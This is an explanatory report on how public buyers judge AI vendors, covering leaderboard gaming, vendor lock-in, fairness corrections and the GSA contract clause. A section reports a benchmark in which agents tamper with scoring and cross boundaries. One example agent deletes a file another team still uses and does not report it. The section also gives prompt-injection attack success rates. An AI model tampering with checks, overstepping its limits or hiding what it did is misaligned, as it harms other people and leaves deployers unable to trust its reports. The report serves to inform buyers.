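*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the scores they chose. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic labs had none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

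The researchers also tested the effect. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model, which they also submitted, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was only noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer that can publish the higher score benefits from noise. The margins were roughly 20 points each way. If they are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 10 points, as in the worked example.

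Arena had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. In their main text, Singh and colleagues put the gain from testing 20 variants at about 50 points in a simulation, but their summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants. Arena objected that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the variants' scores spread. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinking as new votes came in. By the calculation above, 11 points from 50 variants implies a standard deviation of about 5, while 50 points from 20 variants implies about 27. Voting noise is unlikely to be that large on a leaderboard with thousands of votes per model, so Arena's estimate of the gain from luck alone is more realistic.

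Real differences between variants would produce a larger gain, but Arena does not consider that a bias. Its *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. A buyer benefits if the developer then sells that variant and the buyer wants what the voters want. A hospital that needs short, accurate summaries may not want the model that voters like most.

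Singh and colleagues also tested whether developers could train for the leaderboard, by training versions of one model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added Arena data brought little benefit on other tasks. This fits the theory that vendors put their effort into what buyers can see.

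Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that a language model grades the answers, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard's. But that correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of question.

Arena announced plans to address some of these criticisms. It would state that every developer may test several variants before release. When a developer has tested more than ten at once, Arena would label the published score "provisional" until the model has received 2,000 new votes. This would correct for much of the luck in the score, but readers would still not know how many variants the developer had rejected.

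### A score for a different model

A simpler problem arose in April 2025, when Meta announced Llama 4 with a score from a model that customers could not get. The announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, said an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had a rating of 1417 on the leaderboard. Meta released a different version for download.

The operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the experimental model to appeal to human voters, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). They released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons, in which its answers were consistently longer than its opponents', had more formatting and often used emoticons. Techedt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the downloadable version came in 32nd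 when the operators tested it.

Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* says that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customized models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental." But Meta did not say that the rating did not apply to the model it was giving away. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to found a competing company, but his admission also reflected badly on the company where he had worked for more than a decade.

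Meta clearly presented its product favorably here, but the model itself did not favor Meta. A deployer that downloaded Maverick because of the rating got a weaker chatbot than it expected. Someone without data science skills could have avoided the mistake by comparing the model's name on the leaderboard with the name on the download, but they would have had to know that two versions existed.

Other parts of Meta's account held up better. The Decoder reports that independent testers found the Llama 4 models did well on standard tests but struggled with long texts. Meta had advertised that one of the models could take in more than 10 million tokens (pieces of words) at once. The advertisement and the poor results on long texts could both be accurate, because the figure describes how much text the model accepts, not how well it uses that text.

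### A public test by outsiders

Most public data on the safety of AI models still comes from the companies that make them. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses 17 benchmarks to test models from many developers in the same way. Gray Swan keeps the benchmark questions private so that they do not end up in training data.

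One of the benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, it covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each version of a task five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

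| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small gaps in the table may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5's plausible range, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches the figures on either side of it. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. A buyer could not predict a model's result from its developer, since two of Google's models differ by more than 50 percentage points.

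Rankings also change with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material that an agent reads. OpenAI could truthfully advertise the cheating results, and Google could truthfully advertise the injection results. A buyer who saw only one of these advertisements would get a one-sided view of the models.

Poor oversight can make a bad model look good, because a deployer that checks only whether the task is finished will count a run as a success even if the agent cheated. Cheating does not otherwise obviously benefit the vendor. Neither the vendor nor the team that lost its file gained anything from it.

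A city with no data scientists can look up these results for free and get some of the benefit of hiring experts, but only if the vendor discloses which model its product uses. Vendors add their own instructions and tools, so the finished product may cheat more or less than the model did in the tracker's scenarios. Those scenarios also differ from the city's own tasks.

Gray Swan has its own commercial interests. Faisal reports that the company pays for its public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. The injection results give no sign that this work helped Nvidia, whose Nemotron model did very badly, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time over 15 attempts.

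### The case for vendors' own figures

Unlike outsiders, developers can test a model before release, while they can still fix it. They also know which data they trained it on and which settings suit it best. An outsider who uses the wrong settings may understate what the model can do. If buyers ignored every self-reported result, they would lose information that nobody else has, and developers would have less reason to produce it.

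Outside tests can also produce very different figures. Kouremetis reports that 37.1% of passes involved cheating, but also cites two earlier audits. NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the Cybench logs it examined, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. These audits counted different things and used different sets of models, so they do not directly contradict one another. NIST also warns that its review tool can miss cases. A buyer who sees only one outside figure may therefore be no better informed than one who sees only the vendor's.

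Independent testing has confirmed some of the results that vendors report. Hospitals got roughly the accuracy that Epic reported for the second version of its sepsis model, but not for the first. The vendor's reputation was therefore a poor guide to whether a particular figure was right.

A vendor's performance figure deserves more trust when someone else could prove it wrong. For that, the vendor must state which version it tested, on what data and with what settings. None of the results in the 39 FactSheets met this standard, because they all came from data that buyers could not see. Public test data would let buyers see the questions, but those questions could leak into the next model's training data.

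Buyers with the staff to test software on their own data can avoid both problems. A city considering software to review building permits could give each vendor the same few hundred past applications and compare the answers with its own decisions. The vendors could not have trained on those decisions if the city had never released them.

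## What buyers can change after purchase, and vendor lock-in

A city that tests competing products before it buys can choose a different one. Once it has signed a contract, trained its staff and connected the software to its records, it has two main options if a test goes badly: correct the system from outside or pay to replace it. Vendor lock-in occurs when leaving costs so much that the buyer stays despite better options. Expert buyers can be locked in too, because knowing that a system is poor does not make it cheaper to leave.

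### Why leaving a vendor is expensive

Hospital AI depends on the record system. A sepsis model needs current lab results and vital signs, and its alerts have to appear on the screens where nurses already work. The record vendor's model has access to the data and the screens from the first day. A rival's model needs a connection that the record vendor must support and the hospital's staff must maintain.

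Moving data to a new vendor can also be hard. Cloud companies charge egress fees when customers move their data elsewhere. A hospital that replaces a warning tool will want the old tool's scores and alerts to check whether the new tool is better. If the contract doesn't give the hospital the right to export that history in a usable format, it may have to run both tools side by side.

Staff get used to a system's quirks. A nurse who learned to respond to a score of 6 on the first version of Epic's sepsis model has to unlearn that for the second version, where Epic suggests starting at 25. Staff face this relearning even when the vendor stays the same, and a new vendor would add new screens and procedures to learn.

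Prompts tuned to one language model may not work on another. In the flight-booking tests, telling the model to serve only the customer helped with GPT-4o but usually backfired with GPT-5.1. A deployer that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 and kept that prompt could have made the problem worse without noticing. It would have to retest its prompts and any forms or automatic checks it had built around the model's answers.

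Bundled pricing makes rival products look expensive. Epic said its sepsis model was free, so a competing model had to be good enough to justify its entire price. CureIS (2025), a company that sells software mostly to health insurers, alleged in a court complaint that Epic had recently gone further by imposing an "Epic-first Policy" requiring customers to use Epic's version of a product whenever Epic has one.

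The vendor of a hosted model also decides when to retire it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers after complaints. A deployer that has tested one version must test the replacement by the vendor's deadline, and a small hospital may not see enough cases by then for a reliable test. Epic instead let customers stay on the first version of its sepsis model for years, which spared them a forced change but left them with the weaker model.

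### Hospitals and their record vendors

In 2024, 80% of hospitals that used predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplies their electronic records, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), the federal brief on the hospital survey discussed earlier. Other companies' models were used by 52%, and 50% used models they had developed themselves. At least 32% therefore used both their record vendor's models and another company's, so using the record vendor's AI does not rule out using other AI.

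Adoption also varied with the record vendor. In 2024, 90% of the leading vendor's customers used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other vendors' customers. The gap was almost the same in 2023, at 87% to 48%.

Part of the gap reflects who the customers are. Among hospitals in multi-hospital systems, 86% used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The survey included 460 independent hospitals and 883 customers of vendors other than the leader. If all 460 were among those 883, and hospitals in systems adopted AI at the same rate whichever vendor they used, adoption would be 86% among the leader's customers and about 60% among the others. The difference in customers could therefore explain roughly 26 percentage points of the actual 40-point gap.

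The same calculation for hospital size, which also strongly predicts adoption, gives a gap of about 24 points. Neither factor alone can explain the whole difference, but the two combined with money and ownership might. The calculation is approximate because it mixes weighted percentages with unweighted counts.

Convenience is the simplest explanation for the remaining difference. The 90% and 50% figures count hospitals that use any predictive AI, and a model already inside the record system is easy to switch on. Evidence of lock-in would be a hospital keeping its vendor's model after finding a better one. The survey measures neither this nor the quality of the models. Better products may explain some of the adoption, but Epic's first sepsis model spread widely despite poor results in outside tests.

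The table compares how hospitals used AI when at least some of it came from their record vendor and when all of it came from other sources.

| Use of predictive AI in 2024 | Some AI from the record vendor | Other sources only |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting inpatients' risks | 93% | 87% |
| Identifying high-risk outpatients | 88% | 82% |
| Recommending treatments | 53% | 16% |
| Monitoring health | 37% | 17% |
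| Scheduling | 67% | 65% |
| Billing | 58% | 73% |

Hospitals without the record vendor's AI were more likely to use AI for billing but much less likely to use it to recommend treatments. Integration may be the reason, since billing software can process claims after the patient has left, but a treatment recommendation has to reach the doctor during the visit. However, the first column counts AI from any source, so a hospital in that column may have bought its billing tool elsewhere.

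Among hospitals that got their predictive AI only from sources other than their record vendor, the share using it for billing rose from 13% in 2023 to 73% in 2024. Chang and colleagues suggest that the market for administrative tools may be competitive enough that hospitals don't have to rely on their record vendor's products. This is plausible, but these hospitals were only a fifth of those using predictive AI, and a few large chains may account for much of the increase.

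### The lawsuits over Epic's conduct

Texas sued Epic in December 2025, alleging that the company deliberately made it difficult for customers to leave. According to Regulatory Oversight's *Texas Takes Aim at Epic Systems in Sweeping Challenge* (2025), the state says hospitals that adopt Epic become locked in economically and technologically. It accuses Epic of delaying or denying rivals' access to data and of penalizing hospitals that try competing applications. According to HFMA, an association for health care finance professionals, the state also alleges high switching costs, increased fees for customers that do not use Epic exclusively, and training requirements that take hospital IT staff years to meet. One stated aim of the suit is to help Texas hospitals that want to build their own applications combining patient data with AI.

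Epic denies the claims. It says its products work with outside systems and that its customers control access to patient records, according to *Exclusive-FTC probes health records giant Epic Systems, sources say* (Godoy, 2026). If Epic is right about who controls access, a hospital that wants a rival's AI mainly needs the skill to connect it, but if Texas is right, even a hospital with excellent staff could fail to do so.

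The state's claim that Epic holds the records of about 90% of Americans makes hospitals look more dependent on the company than they are. A patient who visits one Epic hospital and three that don't use Epic still counts toward that figure. Among the hospitals that answered the 2024 survey question on AI use, about 58% used the leading vendor's record system.

Texas also alleges that Epic sells systems that by default remove parents' access to a child's records once the child turns 12, in violation of state law. Earlier in 2025, the state reached an agreement requiring a Texas health care provider to restore such access. The agreement suggests that providers can change at least some settings of this kind if their staff notice them.

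In September 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss Particle Health's monopolization claims against Epic, according to Bloomberg Law's *Epic Systems Will Face Part of Health-Records Antitrust Suit* (2025). Particle sells a platform that insurers use to review large numbers of medical records, and it accuses Epic of obstructing potential new clients. In her ruling, quoted by Healthcare Dive, the judge wrote that Particle had identified conduct that seemed inconsistent with how a legitimate competitor would behave.

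At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. Epic calls the suit baseless and says that Particle obtained patient records under false pretenses, which Particle denies. An industry specialist quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward* thinks the case could fail unless Particle proves that insurers' platforms are a separate market from record systems. Even a victory for Particle would be weak evidence about hospitals' choice of AI.

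The suits by Texas and CureIS are pending, according to The Sequoia Project's *CureIS Healthcare, Inc. vs. Epic Systems Corporation* and its page on *Texas v. Epic Systems Corporation*. CureIS's allegation of an Epic-first rule is hard to reconcile with a 2024 survey in which half of hospitals used other companies' AI, but the survey does not refute it, because the survey predates the complaint and covers the customers of every record vendor.

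In August 2026, two sources told Reuters that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating Epic. Godoy reports that the agency had asked other health technology companies how Epic grants or withholds access to data. An investigation could obtain contracts and internal emails, the kind of evidence that exposed Practice Fusion. Proof that Epic had blocked rivals would show that it had made it more expensive for hospitals to leave, but not that its models favor Epic, since a hospital can be locked into an accurate model.

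### What Britain found in cloud computing

Competition officials have studied switching more closely in cloud computing, on which many AI products run. After a two-year investigation, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in its summary, *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025), that competition in the market is not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each held 30% to 40% of the British market in 2024, and fewer than 1% of customers switched providers in a year, according to TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft*. If 1% switched each year, about 90% of customers would still be with their original provider after a decade.

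A low switching rate alone does not prove lock-in, because satisfied customers also stay. But the CMA also found obstacles, and its *Actions on cloud and business software* lists egress fees, technical barriers to switching providers or using several at once, and Microsoft's licensing of its business software for use on the cloud. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that switching is especially rare among smaller businesses. This fits the idea that migration requires skills they lack, though they may also have less to gain from switching.

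Amazon and Microsoft disagree with the findings. The CMA has since accepted voluntary commitments to address its concerns, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments*. The cloud figures are an imperfect guide to AI because moving all of a company's computing takes much more work than replacing one model.

### What a buyer can correct from outside

A buyer that cannot afford to leave its vendor can still adjust the system's outputs, for example by moving an alert threshold. In September 2026, McConvey and colleagues published a test of how much fairer such adjustments can make a student early warning system.

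They used 168,550 records of students entering their first semester at the Ontario college described earlier. They could not experiment on the college's system, so they trained a replica of the same general type and treated it as if a contract had locked it. They applied six published fairness corrections, adapting some where necessary. The corrections could use the replica's risk scores, the students' demographic groups and past outcomes. One also used the college's student data to train a rough substitute for the locked model. None could change the replica's label, inputs, training data or objective.

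The replica could miss a struggling student, who then did not appear on any advisor's list, or flag a successful student, who then took up an advisor's time. The table shows how often each error occurred among the 42,138 students whose records the researchers had set aside for testing.

| Correction | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed | Successful domestic students flagged | Successful international students flagged |
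|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 56% | 8% | 2% |
| Retune one cut-off for everyone | 50% | 56% | 5% | 2% |
| Adjust scores separately for each group | 44% | 56% | 8% | 2% |
| Reclassify borderline students by group | 38% | 58% | 12% | 2% |
| Flip the predictions that look most biased | 44% | 55% | 8% | 2% |
| Correct predictions with a substitute model | 44% | 77% | 8% | 1% |
| Set cut-offs so that half of each group passes | 16% | 9% | 37% | 50% |

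Only the last correction greatly reduced the number of struggling students missed in both groups, and it did so by flagging about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. The researchers chose the 50% target themselves. A higher target would have produced shorter lists but left more struggling students off them.

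The corrections moved errors around because they added almost no information about which students were struggling. Within a group, a new cut-off catches more struggling students only by also flagging more students who are not struggling, the same trade-off as with a sepsis threshold.

Another conflict arises when groups succeed at different rates. Suppose 40 of 100 domestic students and 20 of 100 international students will struggle. A perfect model would flag exactly those 40 domestic and 20 international students. If the college requires 30 flags in each group, it will miss at least 10 struggling domestic students and flag at least 10 international students who don't need help. McConvey and colleagues cite proofs that no method can give such groups equally reliable scores, equal error rates and equal flag rates at once.

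A correction can also improve a fairness figure by making the model miss more of the students who need help. Flipping the most biased-looking predictions reduced the gap between women and men in how often the model recognized successful students, from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3. But the share of struggling students the model missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre," where the dashboard shows progress while advisors overlook more students.

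Two corrections favored international students, although the model already predicted success for 92% of them and only 76% of domestic students. As the researchers had implemented them, both corrections treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, so the gap in predicted success grew from 16 points to 20 or 21. Their advantage was only in the predictions, and a struggling student wrongly predicted to succeed gets no call from an advisor. The substitute-model correction changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised the share of struggling international students wrongly predicted to succeed from 56% to 77%.

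The researchers then set both methods to favor whichever group had the lower rate of predicted success. Reclassifying borderline students now narrowed the gap to 8.6 points, but the model missed 50% of struggling domestic students, up from 44%. The substitute-model method changed nothing, because its rules worked only when the favored group was the smaller one.

A competent analyst could have caught the misdirected correction without the vendor's help. McConvey and colleagues found it by comparing predictions across groups, which takes only outputs and group labels that the college already has. They argue that procurement limits leave a college unable to detect such a mistake, but their results suggest that it can. The mistake is therefore better evidence for the value of expertise than for the harm done by locked models.

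The study covers one college, and the researchers could not check whether their replica made the same predictions as the real system. They used past records, so they did not see how advisors or students would respond to different lists. In one respect, they had less freedom than the college, whose data scientists could add new inputs to the platform they had bought. The study also has no comparison with full access. Better inputs or a better label might have reduced errors for every group, but an in-house team would face the same mathematical conflict between kinds of fairness.

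### Open-weight models and easy swaps

Many developers would reply that lock-in is becoming less of a problem for language models. A deployer can download an open-weight model and keep the files, so nobody can retire the version it has tested. Many hosted models accept requests in similar formats, so a developer can sometimes switch between them by changing a few lines of code. For a simple task such as sorting incoming emails, the deployer can run its old test cases on the new model in an afternoon.

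The reply is right about retired versions and the cost of rewriting software, but it does not help a hospital whose record vendor controls the connection to patient data. Staff still have to learn how the new model behaves, and models can behave very differently, as the open-weight models did when Maier and colleagues gave them the flight-booking task.

Running an open-weight model also takes staff who can set up the computers, keep them secure and check the answers. A deployer without such staff will probably get the model through a vendor, which then chooses the version, writes the system prompt and decides when to replace the model. Open weights therefore reduce dependence on vendors most for deployers that already have expertise.

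Little evidence shows how often deployers change AI suppliers. The hospital survey covers where hospitals get their models but not whether they have dropped a supplier. The growth in billing tools shows that hospitals add suppliers for new tasks, which is easier than replacing one. FEMA and Veterans Affairs retired some of the AI tools described earlier, but those cases are too few to establish a rate.

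Even a reliable rate would be hard to interpret, because a vendor whose customers can leave easily has reason to treat them well, and few will then need to leave. Better evidence would be what deployers do when a clearly better or cheaper model appears, and whether vendors offer better terms to customers who could switch to it. Those customers would also need to recognize the better model. The General Services Administration can, because it tests leading chatbot models itself. A small city with the same interchangeable software but no one to test models would have to rely on the vendors' own scores to choose its next one.

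## What purchasing rules require of AI vendors

That city would need less in-house expertise if a better-staffed government had already negotiated terms the city could use. The most detailed terms of this kind come from the US General Services Administration (GSA), whose contracts supply agencies across the federal government. Its clause 552.239-7001, which took effect on October 19, 2026, covers products built on large language models and overrides conflicting vendor terms. It lets the government test a product and suspend its use, and it requires the vendor to report changes that make the product worse.

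### Whom the GSA clause binds

The clause binds a vendor only through a contract. GSA adopted it as a class deviation, which changes the agency's purchasing rules before the agency formally amends them. Koses (2026) explains in the memo *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (RGO-2026-01) that GSA's contracting staff must follow a deviation until the agency rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. GSA added the AI clause to the memo in late September, and new solicitations had to include it from October 19. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts in exchange for "appropriate consideration," a legal term for something of value.

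Many agencies buy software through GSA's main supply schedule, the Multiple Award Schedule, which GSA updates in numbered refreshes. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA scheduled the clause for Refresh 34 on November 6, 2026. GSA had already moved it from Refresh 31 to Refresh 32, so checking the vendor's current contract for the clause is more reliable than going by the timetable. Vendors have little choice about accepting such a change once GSA offers it to everyone on the schedule. According to the law firm Bradley (2026), GSA rarely grants exceptions and can decline to extend the contracts of vendors that refuse.

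The clause could also benefit some smaller buyers. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave its rights to any body entitled to buy through GSA. State and local governments can buy information technology from the schedule, so under the draft a city could get the same rights as a federal department without negotiating them. It would not have those rights when an employee signs up for a free chatbot, because no GSA contract is involved.

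The final clause applies when a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. It can cover chatbots, agents and document tools, but not AI that the vendor uses only in its own offices. It also excludes systems without a language model, such as Epic's sepsis model, the Ontario college's early warning system and the software that assessed disaster damage for FEMA. The March draft covered all AI systems. By narrowing it, GSA left out the predictive tools for which researchers have the best evidence that what vendors supplied didn't match what deployers needed.

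### How the clause changed

Industry heavily criticized the March draft, and GSA extended the comment period. It published a second draft on June 17, received more than 75 comments over the summer and released the final text in the fall. The table compares the three versions, based on the March text, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

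| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All AI systems | Language models that process government data, except in common products or as an incidental feature | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Vendors must make the most use of models under US control | Vendors need not pass foreign-control rules on to suppliers of fully open models or open-source components |
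| Neutrality | The system must be truthful and nonpartisan | The same, and vendors must not embed partisan judgments through training data, system prompts or other settings | Vendors must make reasonable efforts to prioritize accuracy and objectivity |
| Suppliers | The vendor answers for their compliance | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties for suppliers that handle government data |
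| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | All reasonable costs | Capped at a percentage that the contracting officer fills in | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

Most of the changes made the clause easier for vendors to accept. The exception is suspension, which no longer requires the government to point to a performance problem. The government also kept its right to test through both rounds of comments. Industry therefore had more effect on which products the clause covers and the consequences of a violation than on what the government may examine.

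The rules on neutrality changed the most. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles," and the March draft listed diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "ideological dogmas" that a system must not favor. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause drops the list of principles but still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content." Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that this phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text left less room for political misuse, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. A strong buyer can make a system serve the buyer's politics instead of the vendor's interests, which may not benefit the residents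 who use it.

The neutrality rules do little about commercial favoritism. The June draft covered system prompts, where Wu and colleagues had put their instruction to promote sponsored airlines. But it barred partisan and ideological judgments, which do not include a preference for one airline. The final clause's duty to prioritize objectivity might cover such a case when a user asks for factual information, but a vendor could argue that a recommendation is not factual information.

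### Disclosure and the right to test

Disclosure rules address failures that a buyer cannot see from outside, such as a hidden sponsor or a badly chosen label. Under the March draft, a vendor had 30 days after the award to name every AI system it used in the contract. On request, it also had to provide documents on how the system makes decisions, how the vendor tested it, how well it performed and what known biases it had, including those from advertising, endorsements and corrupt interests. A term like that would have required Practice Fusion to reveal its opioid sponsor to its customers. The company might well have lied, since it concealed the scheme even from prosecutors, but a clinic that later learned of the payment would then have had a clear claim for breach of contract.

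The March list was limited to "existing commercial documentation," so a vendor that had never measured its error rate had no figure to provide and was not required to measure it. According to Letson and colleagues, the June draft added that vendors need not disclose trade secrets, source code or model weights. That exception shouldn't cover an accuracy figure, but vendors have told city staff that such figures are proprietary.

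The final clause still requires vendors to supply documentation and testing methods on request, so someone at the agency has to make the request, read the answer and notice what is missing. The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet has the same weakness, although the clause at least makes answering a contractual duty.

A right to test deals with neglect and plain inaccuracy because the buyer no longer depends on the vendor's figures. The March draft let the government run its own benchmarks at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users," and it required the vendor to supply tools for running them automatically. Testing the deployed system is important because a model can behave differently inside a finished product, as Claude did in Anthropic's coding agent. It would also catch a vendor that advertises one version and delivers another, as Meta did with Llama 4.

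Both drafts let the government keep its benchmarks secret. Secrecy stops vendors from training on the questions, as they could with public test data, but it also prevents them from checking whether a test was fair. The June draft partly compensated by requiring the government to disclose its reasons for terminating a contract.

This right takes more skill to use than any other in the clause. The agency needs test questions that resemble its real work, correct answers to them, and someone who can tell a real difference from chance. The March draft set no passing score, so an agency that wants an acceptance test has to add one to the order. For example, an agency buying a chatbot to answer questions about benefits could require 95% correct answers on 400 past questions before the first payment, but its staff would have to collect the questions, agree on the answers and justify the 95% threshold.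 A less expert agency could borrow a test from a better-staffed one if both use the system for similar work.

### Notice of changes

A system can fail a test that it passed a month earlier. The final clause gives vendors seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less accurate. Both drafts went further and required 30 days' notice before certain planned changes, which in the June draft included replacing the language model. The March draft also asked vendors to make reasonable efforts to let the government try a new model alongside the old one before the switch, for 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one. Such a trial gives a deployer time to rerun its tests, though a month may be too short if the deployer sees few relevant cases.

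The drafts gave vendors seven days to report a problem, which is slow for a hosted chatbot. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after its release, so a notice sent on the seventh day would have come too late to help. The seven days also began only when the vendor identified the problem. Vendors can miss problems, as OpenAI's tests missed the flattery, so the agency would still benefit from testing the chatbot daily with a fixed set of questions.

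Reading a vendor's notice of a change takes less skill than testing the system, because the vendor has to explain what changed. Under the March draft, the explanation had to cover the change's purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any new limitations. A manager with no technical training could read it and tell staff to double-check certain answers. But someone has to test the new version to find out whether it still suits the agency's own work.

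### Limits on data use

Vendors can profit from a customer's data as well as from its fees. Both drafts barred vendors from using government data to train or improve their models or to guide their advertising, sales or business strategy. The June draft added a ban on selling the data. The final clause also defines "government usage context," which covers records that together would reveal how an agency works, even if no single record does. For example, a log of prompts could show which companies an agency is investigating.

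A buyer can obtain this protection with almost no technical skill but would find it very hard to enforce, because outsiders can't easily see what data went into a model. The drafts relied partly on paperwork, such as a written certificate at the end of the contract that the vendor has deleted the data.

These limits have two drawbacks. First, they can keep improvements from reaching other customers. The drafts gave the government ownership of any customized version of the model, and the March draft reserved that version for the government's exclusive use, so a vendor could not pass an expert agency's improvements on to less expert customers who buy the same product. Second, the limits make it harder for the vendor to find its own mistakes. The June draft required controls that keep the vendor's staff from seeing any government data, so the vendor would have to rely on the agency to report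 bad answers. The final clause allows access for technical support, security, maintenance and similar services, but only as far as the work requires.

### Exit and remedies

To limit vendor lock-in, the portability terms in the March draft required vendors to use open formats and let the government export its documents, conversation histories and knowledge bases in a form another system could load. The government also owned the system's past outputs, so an agency could compare a new product's answers with the old one's without running both. But the vendor had to delete its copies when the contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise in writing, so an agency that forgot to export the outputs might be unable to make that comparison.

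Exporting data takes a data engineer, and it removes only one obstacle to leaving a vendor. The March draft also let the agency and vendor use an individual order to revise its terms on data rights, portability and notice of changes, but not those on disclosure or testing. An agency that didn't understand the value of portability could therefore have traded it for a lower price.

Suspension is the simplest remedy, and the final clause puts no conditions on it. But the threat to suspend is credible only if the agency can do without the system for a while. An agency that has already reassigned the staff who used to answer calls may keep a faulty chatbot running because it has no replacement.

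When the government terminates a contract for cause, the vendor owes the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the affected order. If an agency cancels a $2 million order and removal costs $700,000, the vendor pays at most $500,000. The provision does not compensate residents who acted on wrong answers. Liability is also not automatic, as it was in the laboratory market. An agency has to document the failure and justify the termination, and the June draft also required it to give the vendor written notice and a chance to fix the problem.

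The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking. This addresses one way a vendor can take back what it conceded in the contract. Both drafts went further and barred a system from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies, although they did not require vendors to retrain their models. That gives the buyer more control over the system's behavior, but the people affected may lose a safeguard if the vendor's policy was what protected them.

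Small vendors often have no control over the model inside their product. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to Veterans Affairs and gets its AI under another company's non-negotiable terms. Under the March draft that the paper discusses, the small company would have been responsible for the AI supplier's compliance. The final clause calls for best efforts in choosing and overseeing such suppliers, and the company can show that it complied by passing the terms on, obtaining written assurances and documenting its checks. It must also report a material violation to the contracting officer within 72 hours. An agency that receives only a reseller's assurance knows little more about the model than the reseller does.

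### Rules for other buyers

The GSA clause carries out a broader instruction to federal agencies. In April 2025, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22 directed agencies to put certain terms into their AI contracts, according to Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). The terms include limits on training with nonpublic government data, protection against vendor lock-in and continued performance monitoring. The memorandum covers predictive models as well as chatbots, but not national security systems. It binds agencies, and applies to a vendor only when an agency writes its terms into a contract. An agency with few specialists can therefore rely on the GSA clause for a chatbot on a GSA contract, but has to write its own terms for a predictive model.

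The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI purchasing are voluntary. A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025, with one set of clauses for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. The high-risk set follows the EU AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, record keeping and human oversight, and it gives the buyer a right to audit. Public bodies can adopt or change the clauses, which bind a vendor once both sides sign. The AI Act's duties apply to the companies it covers with or without the clauses.

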